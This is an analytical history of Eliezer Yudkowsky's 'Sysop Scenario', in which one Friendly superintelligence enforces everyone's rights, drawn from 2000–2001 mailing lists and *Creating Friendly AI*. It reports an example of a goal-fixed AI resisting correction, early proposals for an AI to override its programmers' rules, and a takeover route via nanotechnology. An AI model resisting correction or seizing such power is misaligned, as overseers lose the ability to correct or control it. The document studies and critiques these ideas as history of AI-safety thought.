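# The Sysop Scenario in Early Friendly AI Writing

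## Where the idea arose and the terms it uses

The Sysop Scenario is a future that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in about 2000. In it, one superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human or group of humans) acts as the operating system of the inhabited world. It prevents anyone from overriding another person's wishes about their own life, and otherwise leaves people alone. The scenario's name and much of its vocabulary come from shared computers, where a system operator, or "sysop", decides what each user has permission to do and the machine blocks everything else.

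The main published account is Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length text on how to build an AI that benefits people. He calls a Sysop "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". Extending the comparison with computing, he describes a person's living space as a "memory partition" and says that someone who tried to turn matter they owned into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. He admits in the same footnote that this sounds like a child's fantasy, and uses the example only to show that an all-powerful system need not be intrusive.

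### The people and the mailing lists

Yudkowsky developed the idea in public, at first on the Extropians mailing list. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described the Extropians as a group of transhumanist futurists centred in California who wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments. Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. According to the later Effective Altruism Forum post *a double feature on the extropians*, prominent members included Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler as well as Yudkowsky. A group opposed to government was a difficult audience for a plan that included a universal enforcer, and someone raised the political objection within a day of the earliest known message on the subject. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) answered that transhumanists distrust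 government because humans evolved to be corruptible and have a terrible record at governing, which is no reason to expect the same of an AI.

He did not yet have his own institution, and signed his messages as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit that published his 2001 text and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates from July 2000, according to a note in his *The Plan to Singularity*. People also argued about the idea on a second mailing list, SL4. In December 2001, in the thread *Sysop yet again*, one contributor remarked that the list's name refers to future shock, the disorientation that very rapid change produces. The contributor found the Sysop idea "rather amusing" because it seemed to assume that people after such a change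 would still be separate individuals and would still value removing risk above whatever they had to give up for it.

### What the participants took for granted

The debates depend on technical forecasts, chiefly about a seed AI, which is an AI designed to understand and repeatedly improve its own design. Each improved version is better at making the next improvement. If the improvements come quickly, the result is a hard takeoff, in which the AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence too fast for people to respond. Yudkowsky puts the time at "days or hours" in one place and "weeks or hours" in another. He contrasts this with a slow takeoff, in which the AI needs months or years just to pass the human level.

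He thought the fast case was the most likely and also the right one to design for, much as an engineer plans a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. An AI that stays benevolent through a leap to superintelligence will probably stay benevolent through slower growth, but one that stays benevolent through slower growth might not do so through a leap. In his account, the first self-improving AI to pass the human level therefore has nearly absolute physical power within its reach, whether or not anyone wants it to. The open questions are how much of that power it takes up and for what purpose.

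The power would come largely through molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could start by working out how proteins fold. It could then order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into protein, which would give it its first molecular machinery in about the time the two laboratories take to fill an order. Nanotechnology would also supply computing power. Using Drexler's calculations for a mechanical computer made of tiny diamond rods, Yudkowsky estimated that a one-kilogram machine could perform 10^21 operations per second, about ten thousand times his upper estimate for the human brain.

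The participants also feared nanotechnology more than almost anything else. *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (Leitl, 2000) quotes Yudkowsky's one-sentence history of the subject. According to Yudkowsky, the transhumanists of the 1980s had ideas for defending the world against "grey goo" (self-replicating nanomachines that run out of control), and in the 1990s the "Singularitarians" proposed to bypass the whole problem with superintelligence. Eugene Leitl was not reassured, and asked how anyone could guarantee that such a mind would keep obeying its constraints while its complexity grew by many orders of magnitude.

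An upload is a human mind running on a computer instead of a brain. In the method Yudkowsky calls classic, a medical nanobot enters the brain, scans a neuron until it can predict the neuron's outputs, and then replaces the neuron. Repeating this for every neuron would move the whole mind to new hardware, perhaps without any loss of consciousness. Uploads matter to the Sysop debates because an uploaded person could upgrade himself into a superintelligence with interests of his own.

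The earliest known statement of the scenario appears in a long argument between Yudkowsky and a correspondent, den Otter, who hoped that a group of people could upload together and escape into space. The two men had already quarrelled over the practicalities in August 1999. Den Otter proposed testing the procedure on animals and then on people who did not grasp its potential. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *IA vs. AI* that nobody could find such volunteers without "grabbing random derelicts off the street".

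Both expected to be short of time. A message by den Otter (1999), *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, records Yudkowsky's estimates from March 1999 that humanity had at most a 30 percent chance of surviving, that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015, and that the most realistic date for the rise of a seed AI was 2020. On these estimates, the likely catastrophe would come at least five years before the likely rescue, which explains much of the urgency in these messages. Neither the war nor the seed AI came by the dates given.

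By March 2000 the two agreed that nobody can coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code, and that nobody knew whether such minds would acquire motives of their own or keep the ones they started with. Yudkowsky summed up their position by calling AI motivations "a coinflip". They disagreed about whether a selfish person should respond by trying to upload himself first or by helping to build a Sysop that would protect him along with everyone else.

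### Friendly AI, goals and subgoals

A year later, Yudkowsky no longer wrote as if he could not influence the outcome. He used "Friendly AI" to mean both an AI built so that its actions benefit humans and humanity, and the theory of how to build one. *Creating Friendly AI* formally defines the term as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers that level and every level above it, so a method that works only while the AI is misinformed or not very intelligent does not count as a solution.

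The Singularity Institute's introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), contrasts Friendly AI with the fictional hostile machine restrained by laws. It argues that an AI has no inborn hostility for safeguards to restrain, because human motives evolved and will not appear in source code by themselves. Benevolence will not appear by itself either, so the programmers have to build the AI's nature, and they have already failed if the finished AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly.

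Yudkowsky used a working model of what a Friendly AI would do, which he called "volition-based Friendliness". Volition here means roughly a person's own will about what happens to them. The AI would avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, try to do something about them when it saw them happening, and try to fulfil people's requests. He thought it possible that only volition would turn out to matter, in which case death would be wrong only insofar as somebody does not want to die. He also required a Friendly AI to be able to handle any moral question a human could.

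The Sysop's place in this theory depends on the distinction between supergoals and subgoals. A supergoal is something the AI values for its own sake. A subgoal is something it wants only because it predicts that the thing will serve a further goal, as a person wants to open the car door in order to drive to work. Yudkowsky gives a numerical example. Suppose doing A is worth 23.75 to a mind and not doing A is worth 8.94, so that A has an advantage of 14.81. An event E with an 83 percent chance of leading to A then has a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29, as a subgoal. If one of A's consequences changes in value so that A is worth only 19, A's advantage drops to 10.06 and E's value to 8.35, though E itself has not changed. If the mind learned that E did not lead to A at all, E would lose this value entirely.

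Supergoals adjust in this way only if somebody designs them to. *What is Friendly AI?* describes a self-modifying car-factory AI whose absolute supergoal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI resists correction because a version of itself that wanted red cars would paint fewer green ones. The proposed remedy is to make supergoals probabilistic, so that the AI treats its present goals as a best guess about what it ought to want and a programmer's correction as evidence.

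Yudkowsky treated the Sysop Scenario as a subgoal and did not propose to write it into the AI as a value or an order. If someone showed that a Sysop would not help, or that the dangers it was supposed to prevent did not exist, he would no longer have a reason to expect one. A Friendly AI that could follow the demonstration would drop the plan, and the programmers would have no say in that decision.

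The decision would fall to the Transition Guide, Yudkowsky's 2001 name for the first successful Friendly AI. The Guide would see humanity through the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the break in history that follows. It would develop nanotechnology or whatever other tools were needed, find out what sort of existence was possible afterward, and settle how much of the future it should decide. Yudkowsky thought it likely that the Guide would build a Sysop or turn itself into one, though it might instead conclude that it should never acquire great power. He developed his reasons partly in opposition to the many independent communities in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*.

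This was a change from the previous year. In March 2000 the Sysop's rules were "suggestions" from the programmers, a default if the new mind discovered no objective morality to follow instead. On 15 March 2001 another correspondent, Jim Fehlinger, raised the possibility of a Sysop programmed to shut itself down once those in its care had developed far enough. Yudkowsky (2001) answered, "Programmed? No, not programmed," in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, and described a Sysop as a Friendly superintelligence that has itself decided that a Sysop Scenario serves Friendliness best. An objection to the 2000 version may therefore not apply to the 2001 version.

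### The order of events

Nobody has established when Yudkowsky first used the word "Sysop". The earliest known case is *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a message sent to the Extropians list on 12 March 2000. In it he writes of a "Sysop Mind" and a "Sysop API", the interface through which an upgraded den Otter would have to act on the outside world. He may well have used the word earlier, since he does not explain it and opens by asking den Otter to resume a discussion that had broken off "a few months back", after the two had traded very long posts. The word could date from that exchange in late 1999 or early 2000.

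The thread was still running on 26 March, when Yudkowsky dismissed perfect uploading at the first attempt as impossible. By September the full phrase "Sysop Scenario" was in use on the list, in a debate about the Earthweb, a scheme for joining many human minds into one problem-solving network. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, argued that such a network would be faster and more knowledgeable than any individual but would not be superintelligent, because each thought would still have to fit inside one human head. In a later message in the Earthweb thread, the network is described as at most an intermediate stage on the way to something stable like the Sysop Scenario.

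That same September he set aside a longer paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI", to write what he expected to be a small companion piece on Friendly AI. It took eight months. He put unfinished pages online from January 2001, and on 18 April Yudkowsky (2001) announced a draft for open commentary in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* By then it was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper it belonged to. The draft's table of contents already has an interlude, "Of Transition Guides and Sysops", with a part headed "The Sysop Scenario". The interlude takes up 10 of about 740 kilobytes, which fits Yudkowsky's description of the scenario as a side issue. He included it because a mind running all of human space would be the most extreme test of whether its makers had got Friendliness right.

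In May he split the paper in two and gave the part on Friendly AI its present title, *Creating Friendly AI*. The Singularity Institute released version 1.0 on 15 June 2001, together with a set of guidelines for AI projects. The institute later changed its name and then reissued the text in a new typesetting.

List members seem to have argued about the interlude far more than its short length would suggest. An Extropians thread in August 2001 was titled *Sysops and enlightened despots*. In December, *The Politics of Dancing* compared the Sysop Scenario with Gordon Worley's rival "Unix Scenario", in which fixed physical rules provide the protection, with no mind behind them. The arguments continued through 2002. In May 2004, Yudkowsky published a proposal he first called collective volition and later coherent extrapolated volition. Under this proposal, an AI would act on the wishes humanity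 would agree on if it knew more and thought better.

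## The argument for one system that enforces the rules

In March 2000 the Sysop was still a fallback in case a superintelligence found no objective morality, meaning right answers about what to do that hold for everyone. If it found such answers, it would act on them, whatever its programmers had written. In his opening message to den Otter, Yudkowsky suggested giving it goals with "momentum", which it would otherwise carry out "for lack of anything better to do". Under these goals, it would offer people the chance to upload and upgrade themselves, and it would stop anyone who accepted from harming others.

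Den Otter objected that this was inconsistent, because a rule against harming others assumes that its author already knows what is right, while Yudkowsky held that only an unrestricted superintelligence could find that out. Yudkowsky answered on 13 March that his rules were a default, meant to give humanity the happiest outcome if the AI "fails to discover different motivations". In that case, there would be no objective standard by which his scenario could be worse than any other.

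This answer removes the inconsistency, but it means that the Sysop would protect people only if the search for objective morality found nothing. Yudkowsky accepted this. On 15 March he wrote that if he and den Otter were superintelligent, and a third mind with objective knowledge decided that the two of them needed killing, they would agree and commit suicide. On 26 March he added that an objective purpose would override his altruism unless that purpose happened to confirm it.

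### Why he expected a superintelligence to find moral facts

Yudkowsky had held this view since at least 1997. In a later essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs his old reasoning as an argument about expected value. If u is the probability that anything matters, and V is the value of an action if something does, then the action's expected value is u × V + (1 − u) × 0, or u × V. Changing u scales the expected value of every action by the same factor and does not change their ranking, so someone who doubts that life has meaning should still act as if it does. Since humans have failed to work out what the meaning is, they should build a mind that can. In a message of 4 December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) called it "unqualifiedly good" that a superintelligence should find the answer and act on it, whatever the answer was.

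The philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned the last step that same week. He said a sufficiently intelligent mind might recognise good and bad and still have no motivation to do good. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer", because the designers would get the values wrong. An AI with too rigid a definition of "human", for example, might keep people alive for trillions of years but forbid them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom. He gave built-in constraints about a 1 percent chance of leading to a good future, and wanted the AI to look for correct answers instead.

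That is a serious worry about built-in values, but it does not answer Bostrom's objection. Yudkowsky's January 1999 definition of objective morality, "the set of choices made by an SI" (a superintelligence), does not answer it either. The definition makes superintelligences moral by definition and leaves open whether anyone else should welcome their choices. The first rule of his philosophy, which he called Externalism, was that morality is a reality outside ourselves, but he said he had no idea what it required and was building superintelligences to find out.

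Yudkowsky's better argument came from evolution. Natural selection worked mainly on individuals, so each human reasons about morality with a bias towards himself. A designed mind need not have that bias. If such minds reached the same goals from different starting points, he argued, their agreement would resemble agreement about facts. This claim is only conditional, because the argument gives no reason to think their goals would converge. Den Otter replied that all known goals depend on whoever holds them, and that objective morality was "wild speculation".

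An AI that searched for moral facts forever would never get to the default. Yudkowsky proposed that it stop once it would probably have found any objective morality that existed, since a long failed search is evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI starts with a 50 percent probability that objective morality exists, and that its search would succeed 90 percent of the time if it did. After a failed search, the probability falls to about 9 percent. Den Otter pointed out that the AI would still be making an educated guess, and that a mind with no limit on its growth might never finish looking.

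Yudkowsky's position changed in stages. In March 1999 he said he had separated the design of the AI's goals from the idea of objective morality. He said the AI needed to assume only that one option in a choice was "most correct", perhaps only for that AI. By September 2000 he was describing a design with one part for the case where life has a meaning and default goals for the case where it has none. Having made the same change in his own thinking gave him some confidence, but it is weak evidence about how an AI would behave.

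In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he rejects the original argument outright. He had thought that any mind able to work out what it "should" do would be moved to do it, and had assumed that whatever moved every mind would also be what humans mean by "right". Bostrom's later orthogonality thesis, as *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* puts it, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is correct, the default rules were the only part of the March 2000 plan that could have protected anyone.

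### A peace treaty among superintelligences

Yudkowsky argued to den Otter, in purely selfish terms, that the default should be a single enforcer. Suppose that den Otter and 999 others upload themselves, upgrade on separate hardware and become "Powers", the list's word for superintelligences. If the laws of physics give defence an absolute advantage, all thousand are safe, but Yudkowsky thought this very unlikely given the history of weapons. If attack has the advantage, they fight until one is left, so each has a 0.1 percent chance of surviving.

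Yudkowsky argued that the group would do better to build a Sysop that divides the resources equally and prevents its members from attacking one another. He wrote that attack may beat defence in the physical world, "but not in software". He assumed the operating system would have no flaws for an attacker to exploit. If the group built this Sysop, it would arrive at his own plan by a longer and more dangerous route.

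Yudkowsky gave the Sysop a 30 percent chance of working and gave fighting it out a 0.1 percent chance. When den Otter asked where the figures came from, Yudkowsky said that the 0.1 percent came from giving each of a thousand rivals an equal chance, and that he had pulled the 30 percent "out of thin air". Den Otter answered that the Sysop's true chance could then be anything, including less than 0.1 percent.

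By 26 March Yudkowsky had replaced the two numbers with ranges. He put the chance of getting 10^47 particles to compute with under the Sysop at 10 to 70 percent, and the chance of getting 10^56 by uploading at between 0.0000001 and 0.1 percent. These figures favour den Otter, because the Sysop's expected yield is at most 7 × 10^46 particles, while uploading's is at least 10^47. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on his separate claim that a thousand times the mass does not bring a thousand times the fun.

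He had tested den Otter on this point by asking whether he would prefer a guaranteed six-billionth of the Solar System or a one-in-six-billion chance of all of it. The expected amount of matter is the same in both cases. Den Otter took the guaranteed share, and so conceded that extra matter is worth less and less to him. But he called the odds unrealistic, because his real competitors would be a small technical elite, and added that building an AI was also a gamble.

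### The polises of *Diaspora*

A year later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky began his argument for a Sysop with the world of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. He no longer argued from the interests of one selfish survivor, and he did not mention objective morality in the argument. In the novel, most of humanity has uploaded and lives in "polises", self-governing communities of minds that each run on one computer system. Yudkowsky imagines each polis as perhaps a few metres across, with trillions or quintillions of inhabitants, though Egan gives no figure. The inhabitants are called citizens, and the polises together form a Coalition. A few robots travel the Solar System, and a small population of biological humans, the "fleshers", remains on Earth. Some fleshers have modified their genes, and others are much like people today.

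Yudkowsky admired the book but thought its people far too human, since none of them is a superintelligence. He also thought Egan had skipped the question of why such a world is at peace. Its citizens are free, immortal and rich, but it takes only one aggressor to start a war. During the twentieth century, the means of attack became far more powerful than the means of defence, and no existing shield could withstand a direct hit from a nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky wrote that either attack or defence could have the advantage at the limit of possible technology. He argued that a world of independent polises turns out badly in both cases.

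### If attack beats defence

Yudkowsky asks how a world like Egan's could grow out of the present one. He supposes that each seed AI, on passing the human level, becomes the operating system of its own polis, so that everyone can choose a definition of Friendliness and live under it. In his imagined sequence of such AIs, twelve are good and two are "evil solipsists", which leave the outside world alone. The fifteenth is an "evil aggressor", which consumes everyone in the Solar System who is not already behind the impregnable defences of an existing superintelligence. No further AIs follow it. He compares the process to turning over a deck of cards until the ace of spades comes up.

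If each AI independently has a chance p of being an aggressor, the probability of at least one aggressor among n AIs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Yudkowsky gives no value for p, but if it were 1 percent, the probability would pass one half at 69 AIs, reach about 63 percent at 100 and exceed 99 percent at 500. A single Sysop with the same 1 percent risk of turning out bad would be much safer, however many people lived under it.

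This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs fail independently. They may instead fail for a shared reason, such as a mistake in a theory that all their builders relied on. If every possible fault were shared, either all the AIs would be aggressors or none would, and the total risk would stay at 1 percent for any number of them. The table's figures are again illustrative. Its middle column shows a case in between, with a 0.5 percent chance of a fault common to all the AIs plus a separate 0.5 percent chance for each one.

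| Number of AIs | All faults separate | Half shared, half separate | All faults shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% | 1% |

Shared faults slow the rise in risk, but as long as each AI also has some chance of failing on its own, a long enough run will produce an aggressor. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, separate faults are fairly plausible because each group builds its AI to its own definition of Friendliness. He also understood the danger of shared faults. When den Otter suggested several Sysops that would check one another, Yudkowsky replied that using many individuals with the same architecture was "asking for trouble".

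The 1 percent figure for the single Sysop also needs re-examining, because a polis endangers its neighbours only if its AI is aggressive, whereas any serious fault in a Sysop affects everyone. Yudkowsky's run of fifteen AIs illustrates the difference, though he did not offer it as an estimate. Three of the fifteen are bad, and one is aggressive. A Sysop drawn from them at random would have a 20 percent chance of being bad, while a hundred independent AIs, each with a one-in-fifteen chance of aggression, would include at least one aggressor more than 99 percent of the time. The Sysop is still the safer option in this comparison, but 20 percent is a large risk when it applies to everyone at once.

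The claim that one aggressor is enough is harder to defend. In Yudkowsky's own account, the aggressor takes only those without impregnable defences, so the older polises might survive. To destroy them too, a newcomer would have to defeat rivals that have more matter, have had more time to improve themselves, and have good reason to join forces.

His views on the speed of self-improvement make such a newcomer look even weaker. In March 2000 he argued that upgrading is a runaway process, in which the first mind to rewrite its own source code becomes the only Power. If so, the hundredth AI would be no threat to the first. The deck-of-cards argument then makes more sense as advice to the first superintelligence, which could prevent later AIs from becoming dangerous but might decide to leave them alone. Every AI it left unsupervised would be another card. If the established polises agreed to jointly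 inspect all newcomers, they would be doing much of a Sysop's job.

People on the list suggested alternatives. A correspondent signing as sayke wanted to leave for Alpha Centauri. Yudkowsky answered that distance would protect him from a war fought with nanotechnology but not from a hostile Power, and that even the Andromeda galaxy would not be far enough. Den Otter preferred deterrence, in which nobody attacks because everyone can retaliate. On 15 March Yudkowsky dismissed this as unworkable among Powers. By 26 March he gave a 20 to 40 percent chance that such a standoff would be physically stable, if each side could detect an unstoppable attack in time to launch an unstoppable reply. He still saw no way to reach it, because all the rivals would have to advance to that level at the same speed.

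The 2001 argument covers only worlds where either attack or defence wins, and it leaves out deterrence. Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons as proof that attack has the advantage, but these weapons have so far also kept the states that own them from using them on one another. Deterrence works only on a mind that wants to go on existing, and an AI with unknown goals may not want that.

Several kinds of evidence would help test this half of the argument. Physics might show whether a defender can hold off an attacker with equal resources, or at least see the attack coming. Experience with many AI systems might show how often they fail independently and how often they fail for the same reason. The first self-improving AI's lead over the second would also matter, since a large and lasting lead would remove the danger from latecomers. Yudkowsky's evidence in 2001 was a century of human weapons, which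 is weak evidence about the limits of technology.

### If defence beats attack

Impenetrable defences would end the danger of conquest, but Yudkowsky thought they would create a worse moral problem. Inside one polis, a ruling class might create countless trillions of conscious beings to torture them. He called such a polis an "evil polis" or "hell polis". Because its defences would be impenetrable, outsiders could not stop the torture even if they knew about it.

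A Sysop would have to prevent this from the start, because no one could get in once the defenses were in place. Yudkowsky allowed that communities like Egan's might exist on top of the Sysop, each with its own virtual operating system, or "Sysop skin". If anyone tried to use a skin to create and abuse another conscious being, the Sysop would intervene. He expected it to keep some presence even on an Earth left to biological humans, in case one of them set up a hell polis or made "a tormentable AI on their home computer".

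The numerical case for a Sysop is weaker here than when attack wins. Suppose again, purely for illustration, that there are 100 polises of equal size, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being a hell. The probability that at least one is a hell is about 63 percent, but on average only 1 percent of citizens live in one. A single Sysop with a 1 percent chance of being equally bad produces the same average, because in one case out of a hundred everybody suffers. With separate polises, some people probably live in a hell, but most almost certainly do not. A Sysop makes it likely that nobody does, but leaves a small chance that everybody does, with no one outside to object.

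Yudkowsky therefore needs more than the existence of hell polises to support his argument. He could argue that the builders of one Sysop would take more care than the builders of a hundred polises, so its risk would be lower. He could also point out that in his own description the torturers create their victims. An evil polis might then hold far more people than a good one, which would raise the average share of people in hell well above 1 percent. Or he could hold that any preventable hell is intolerable, whatever the average share is. None of these positions is unreasonable, but he does not argue for any of them in his discussion of the polises.

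The argument is also in some tension with his belief that power need not corrupt an AI as it corrupts humans. That belief makes a Sysop look safer, but it also makes cruel AIs look rarer, which leaves human rulers and badly built AIs as the likely sources of a hell polis. The strength of the case then depends on how many polises humans or former humans would run.

The danger depends on three questions for which Yudkowsky gives no estimates. The first is whether a polis can block all inspection as well as all attack. If outsiders could see in and cut off its energy or raw materials, they might rescue its victims without a universal system. The second is whether minds running on a computer can suffer, which he assumes throughout. The third is how many people able to build a private world would want to fill it with victims.

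### A conclusion for the AI to reach

The Sysop Scenario was a subgoal and not a "moral primitive", so the programmers would not choose between it and the alternatives, in which a Friendly AI runs a single polis or stays at the human level and tries to do good there. A project that built a Friendly AI therefore could not promise the public that there would or would not be a Sysop.

Yudkowsky illustrates the distinction between values and predictions with an imaginary planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left, and both treat the question as a moral one, but both want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller could find out which side is safer and send the cars there without joining either party. Yudkowsky thought the quarrel over the Sysop was mostly about predictions rather than values, since most opponents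 objected to the consequences they expected from imposing one system on everybody.

He had an earlier version of this idea in March 2000, when he held that an instruction to an AI is stable only if the AI would come up with it again after someone deleted it. He used this test to reject a compromise in which the AI would pause before it could discover objective morality, and give humanity a few thousand subjective millennia to enjoy first. He argued that an AI unsure whether to pause would reason that a little more intelligence would settle the question, and so would keep upgrading. By September 2000 he was applying the same idea to the Sysop, which he called "a logical consequence" that might not need to appear in the AI's instructions.

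In 2001 he listed four statements that, if true, would lead a Friendly AI to prefer many independent civilisations:

- No single entity can be trusted with power.
- It is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket.
- It is morally unacceptable to impose any one underlying moral rule, including this one.
- The frustration of people who simply hate Sysops would outweigh the frustration of people in hell polises.

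Yudkowsky calls all four statements factual, and the first two are. Whether power corrupts minds that did not evolve depends on how such minds behave, and he says his advice to the Transition Guide, to become as powerful as possible as fast as possible, holds only if power does not corrupt them. The danger of relying on a single system depends on how often systems fail and how much their failures share a cause. The fourth statement is partly factual, because it predicts how many people would be unhappy and how unhappy they would be, but it also requires deciding whether annoyance at a Sysop and torture in a hell polis belong on the same scale.

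The third statement is a moral claim, so two people might agree on every prediction about Sysops and polises and still disagree about whether anyone may impose a rule on people who reject it. A Friendly AI would also have to answer that question before deciding to build a Sysop, and the comparison with traffic accidents does not help it do so.

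## How the Sysop was meant to work

Yudkowsky would not promise that a Friendly AI would build a Sysop, but he described how one might work. His description is in a few pages and two footnotes of *Creating Friendly AI* and in mailing list messages from 2001, many of them written to answer one person's question. Brian Atkins, his colleague at the Singularity Institute, supplied some of the missing details.

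### The four steps

Yudkowsky describes the transition in four steps, assuming a hard takeoff and a Transition Guide that has decided in favour of a Sysop. The Guide first develops nanotechnology by whichever route takes the least physical time, since laboratory work would delay it more than thinking would. It then builds a Sysop or improves itself into one. Next, the Sysop sweeps the Earth with its agents, which could be nanobots or something much smaller, such as "femtobots" on the scale of an atomic nucleus, depending on the limits of technology. Finally, it offers every living person a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on Earth. Anyone undecided can stay for a while and think about it.

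The Sysop puts its agents everywhere before asking people anything. They can choose whether to upload, but they live under a Sysop either way.

Yudkowsky listed these steps in reply to the common worry that only the rich would benefit from the Singularity. He thought that could happen only if progress were slow and no Friendly superintelligence were in charge. A superintelligence with nanotechnology can make what it needs, so it has no reason to charge for uploading.

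The Solar System has a mass of about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, nearly all of it in the Sun. Each person's six-billionth share would be about 3.3 × 10^20 kilograms, roughly a third of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. That is about 2 × 10^47 protons and neutrons, close to the 10^47 particles Yudkowsky had mentioned to den Otter in March 2000, so he seems to have been counting the Sun. Without the Sun, each share would still be about 440 trillion tonnes.

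### The permission layer

After the transition, people would own their matter but handle it through the Sysop. Worley (2001), who objects to this rule in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, quotes Yudkowsky's short version of it: people control their own "computronium" (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) through the Sysop API, and they get an error if they try to violate a citizen's rights. A citizen is any being whose volition the Sysop protects, whether biological, uploaded or artificial.

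Suppose a man owns a block of matter. To reshape it, he sends an instruction through the Sysop's interface, much as a program asks an operating system to write to memory. If he asks for a chair, he gets one. If he dislikes feeling supervised, Yudkowsky suggests that the interface could become transparent, so that the man seems to be working on the matter directly. He could probably have a laser as well. Atkins (2001) writes in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* that the Sysop would place no limits on technologies, only on using them against a person or group.

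The Sysop refuses only when someone tries to turn the block into a laser aimed at his neighbour's house. The block does not change, and he gets the "illegal operation" message. The house is never hit, so there is no damage to repair or crime to punish. If the neighbour had asked him to burn the house down, the same instruction should go through, because the test is whether the person affected consents.

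This works only if nobody can get matter that the Sysop does not control. On 15 March 2001 a correspondent, Justin Corwin, asked why he could not fly away. Yudkowsky answered that a starship has to be made of something, and that all the matter in the Solar System would be "SysopMatter". Anything Corwin built at Alpha Centauri would come from SysopMatter tools that produce more SysopMatter, so the permission layer would travel with him. He would notice it only if he wanted to or if he tried to harm someone without their consent.

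Yudkowsky allowed one exception, supposing that unmodified biological bodies could "probably be safely Sysop-free". The Sysop could keep a knife from cutting because the knife would be SysopMatter, but a fist would not be, and he does not explain in that message how the Sysop would stop one biological person from strangling another. His examples of what the Sysop would guard against on Earth all involve advanced technology.

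The Sysop also has to recognise harmful uses. Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist researcher, objected in August 2001 that it would have to process about as much information as the whole society it oversaw, and grow whenever that society did. Atkins replied that it needed to be only as intelligent as the most complex being in its territory. It could simulate each new thing it encountered to find out what that thing does, then store the result as a "recipe" for next time. As its territory grew, it could send copies of itself to new places. He expected the overhead to be fairly stable, like that of electricity or government.

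Stored recipes would save effort on objects that recur unchanged, but would help much less with minds, which learn and make new plans. Simulating a mind also raises a problem that Atkins does not mention. Corwin asked whether he could simulate human-level minds for an experiment and then erase them. Yudkowsky said Corwin could not simulate them in enough detail to create actual citizens, and would have to study the problem more abstractly. If that is right, the Sysop cannot freely run detailed simulations of the people it is checking either, since each simulation could be another person with rights. It would have to predict them from less detailed models, and would sometimes be wrong.

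### Sysop skins and life on Earth

Atkins compared the permission layer to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things and leaves people to build what they like on top. In another message that day, Atkins quoted a description of the scenario with the same freedom in politics, where some people might form governments or societies inside the Sysop's territory and others might take no part in any.

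Sysop skins were meant to let communities set their own rules. A community running on its own skin might ban lasers or money among members who accept the ban. But it could not permit its leaders to torture anyone, because every instruction that passes through the skin must also pass through the layer underneath.

Yudkowsky doubted that the future would look like this, because a set of communities with different rules "doesn't seem strange enough". He was similarly cautious about whether Earth would be set aside for people who refuse to change, which would happen only if enough people wanted it. He called such people "pedestrians", a term he took from someone using the name Debbie the Roboteer. Like pedestrians among drivers, they would be slower and less sheltered than others, but would still be protected from harm.

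He proposed that the people who stay on Earth can fairly keep it if their share of humanity is at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Earth has about three millionths of that mass, so 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough. If the Sun does not count, Earth's share is about 0.22 percent and the number rises to about 13 million, though more people than that might well prefer to stay.

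The Sysop's presence on Earth would protect those who stayed there. Without it, someone who refused every upgrade would be helpless against a neighbour who built a superintelligence in his garage. Yudkowsky hoped that this presence would be "utterly unobtrusive", but he did not offer the option of an Earth without it.

### Shares and the minimum holding

An equal division of the Solar System would not stay equal for long if people could copy themselves. Yudkowsky credits Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* with raising the problem. Suppose two people hold 1,000 units of matter each, and the Sysop redivides everything equally whenever a new person appears. If one of them makes 998 copies of himself, 1,000 people must share 2,000 units. The other person is left with two units, having lost 998 because of a decision he had no part in. Yudkowsky imagined humanity cloning itself into poverty this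 way within three subjective seconds of the Singularity.

Under Yudkowsky's remedy, the Sysop would divide the Solar System once, among the people alive at the time, and keep track of property from then on. It would also require anyone who creates a new citizen to give that citizen at least a "Minimum Living Space" (MLS). On 19 March 2001, Yudkowsky described the MLS as enough matter for a superintelligence to run at full speed without exhausting its storage until the universe ends or new territory becomes available.

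Together, the two rules limit the population. If the minimum is one unit, a founder with 1,000 units who keeps one for himself can create at most 999 new citizens. Letting them reproduce does not raise this limit, because each can pass on only what it has received. With R units and a minimum of m, the founder and all his descendants can number at most R/m at any one time. If a founder with 1,000 units doubled his numbers at every step, they would reach 512 after nine doublings and run out of units during the tenth, without reducing his neighbour's holdings.

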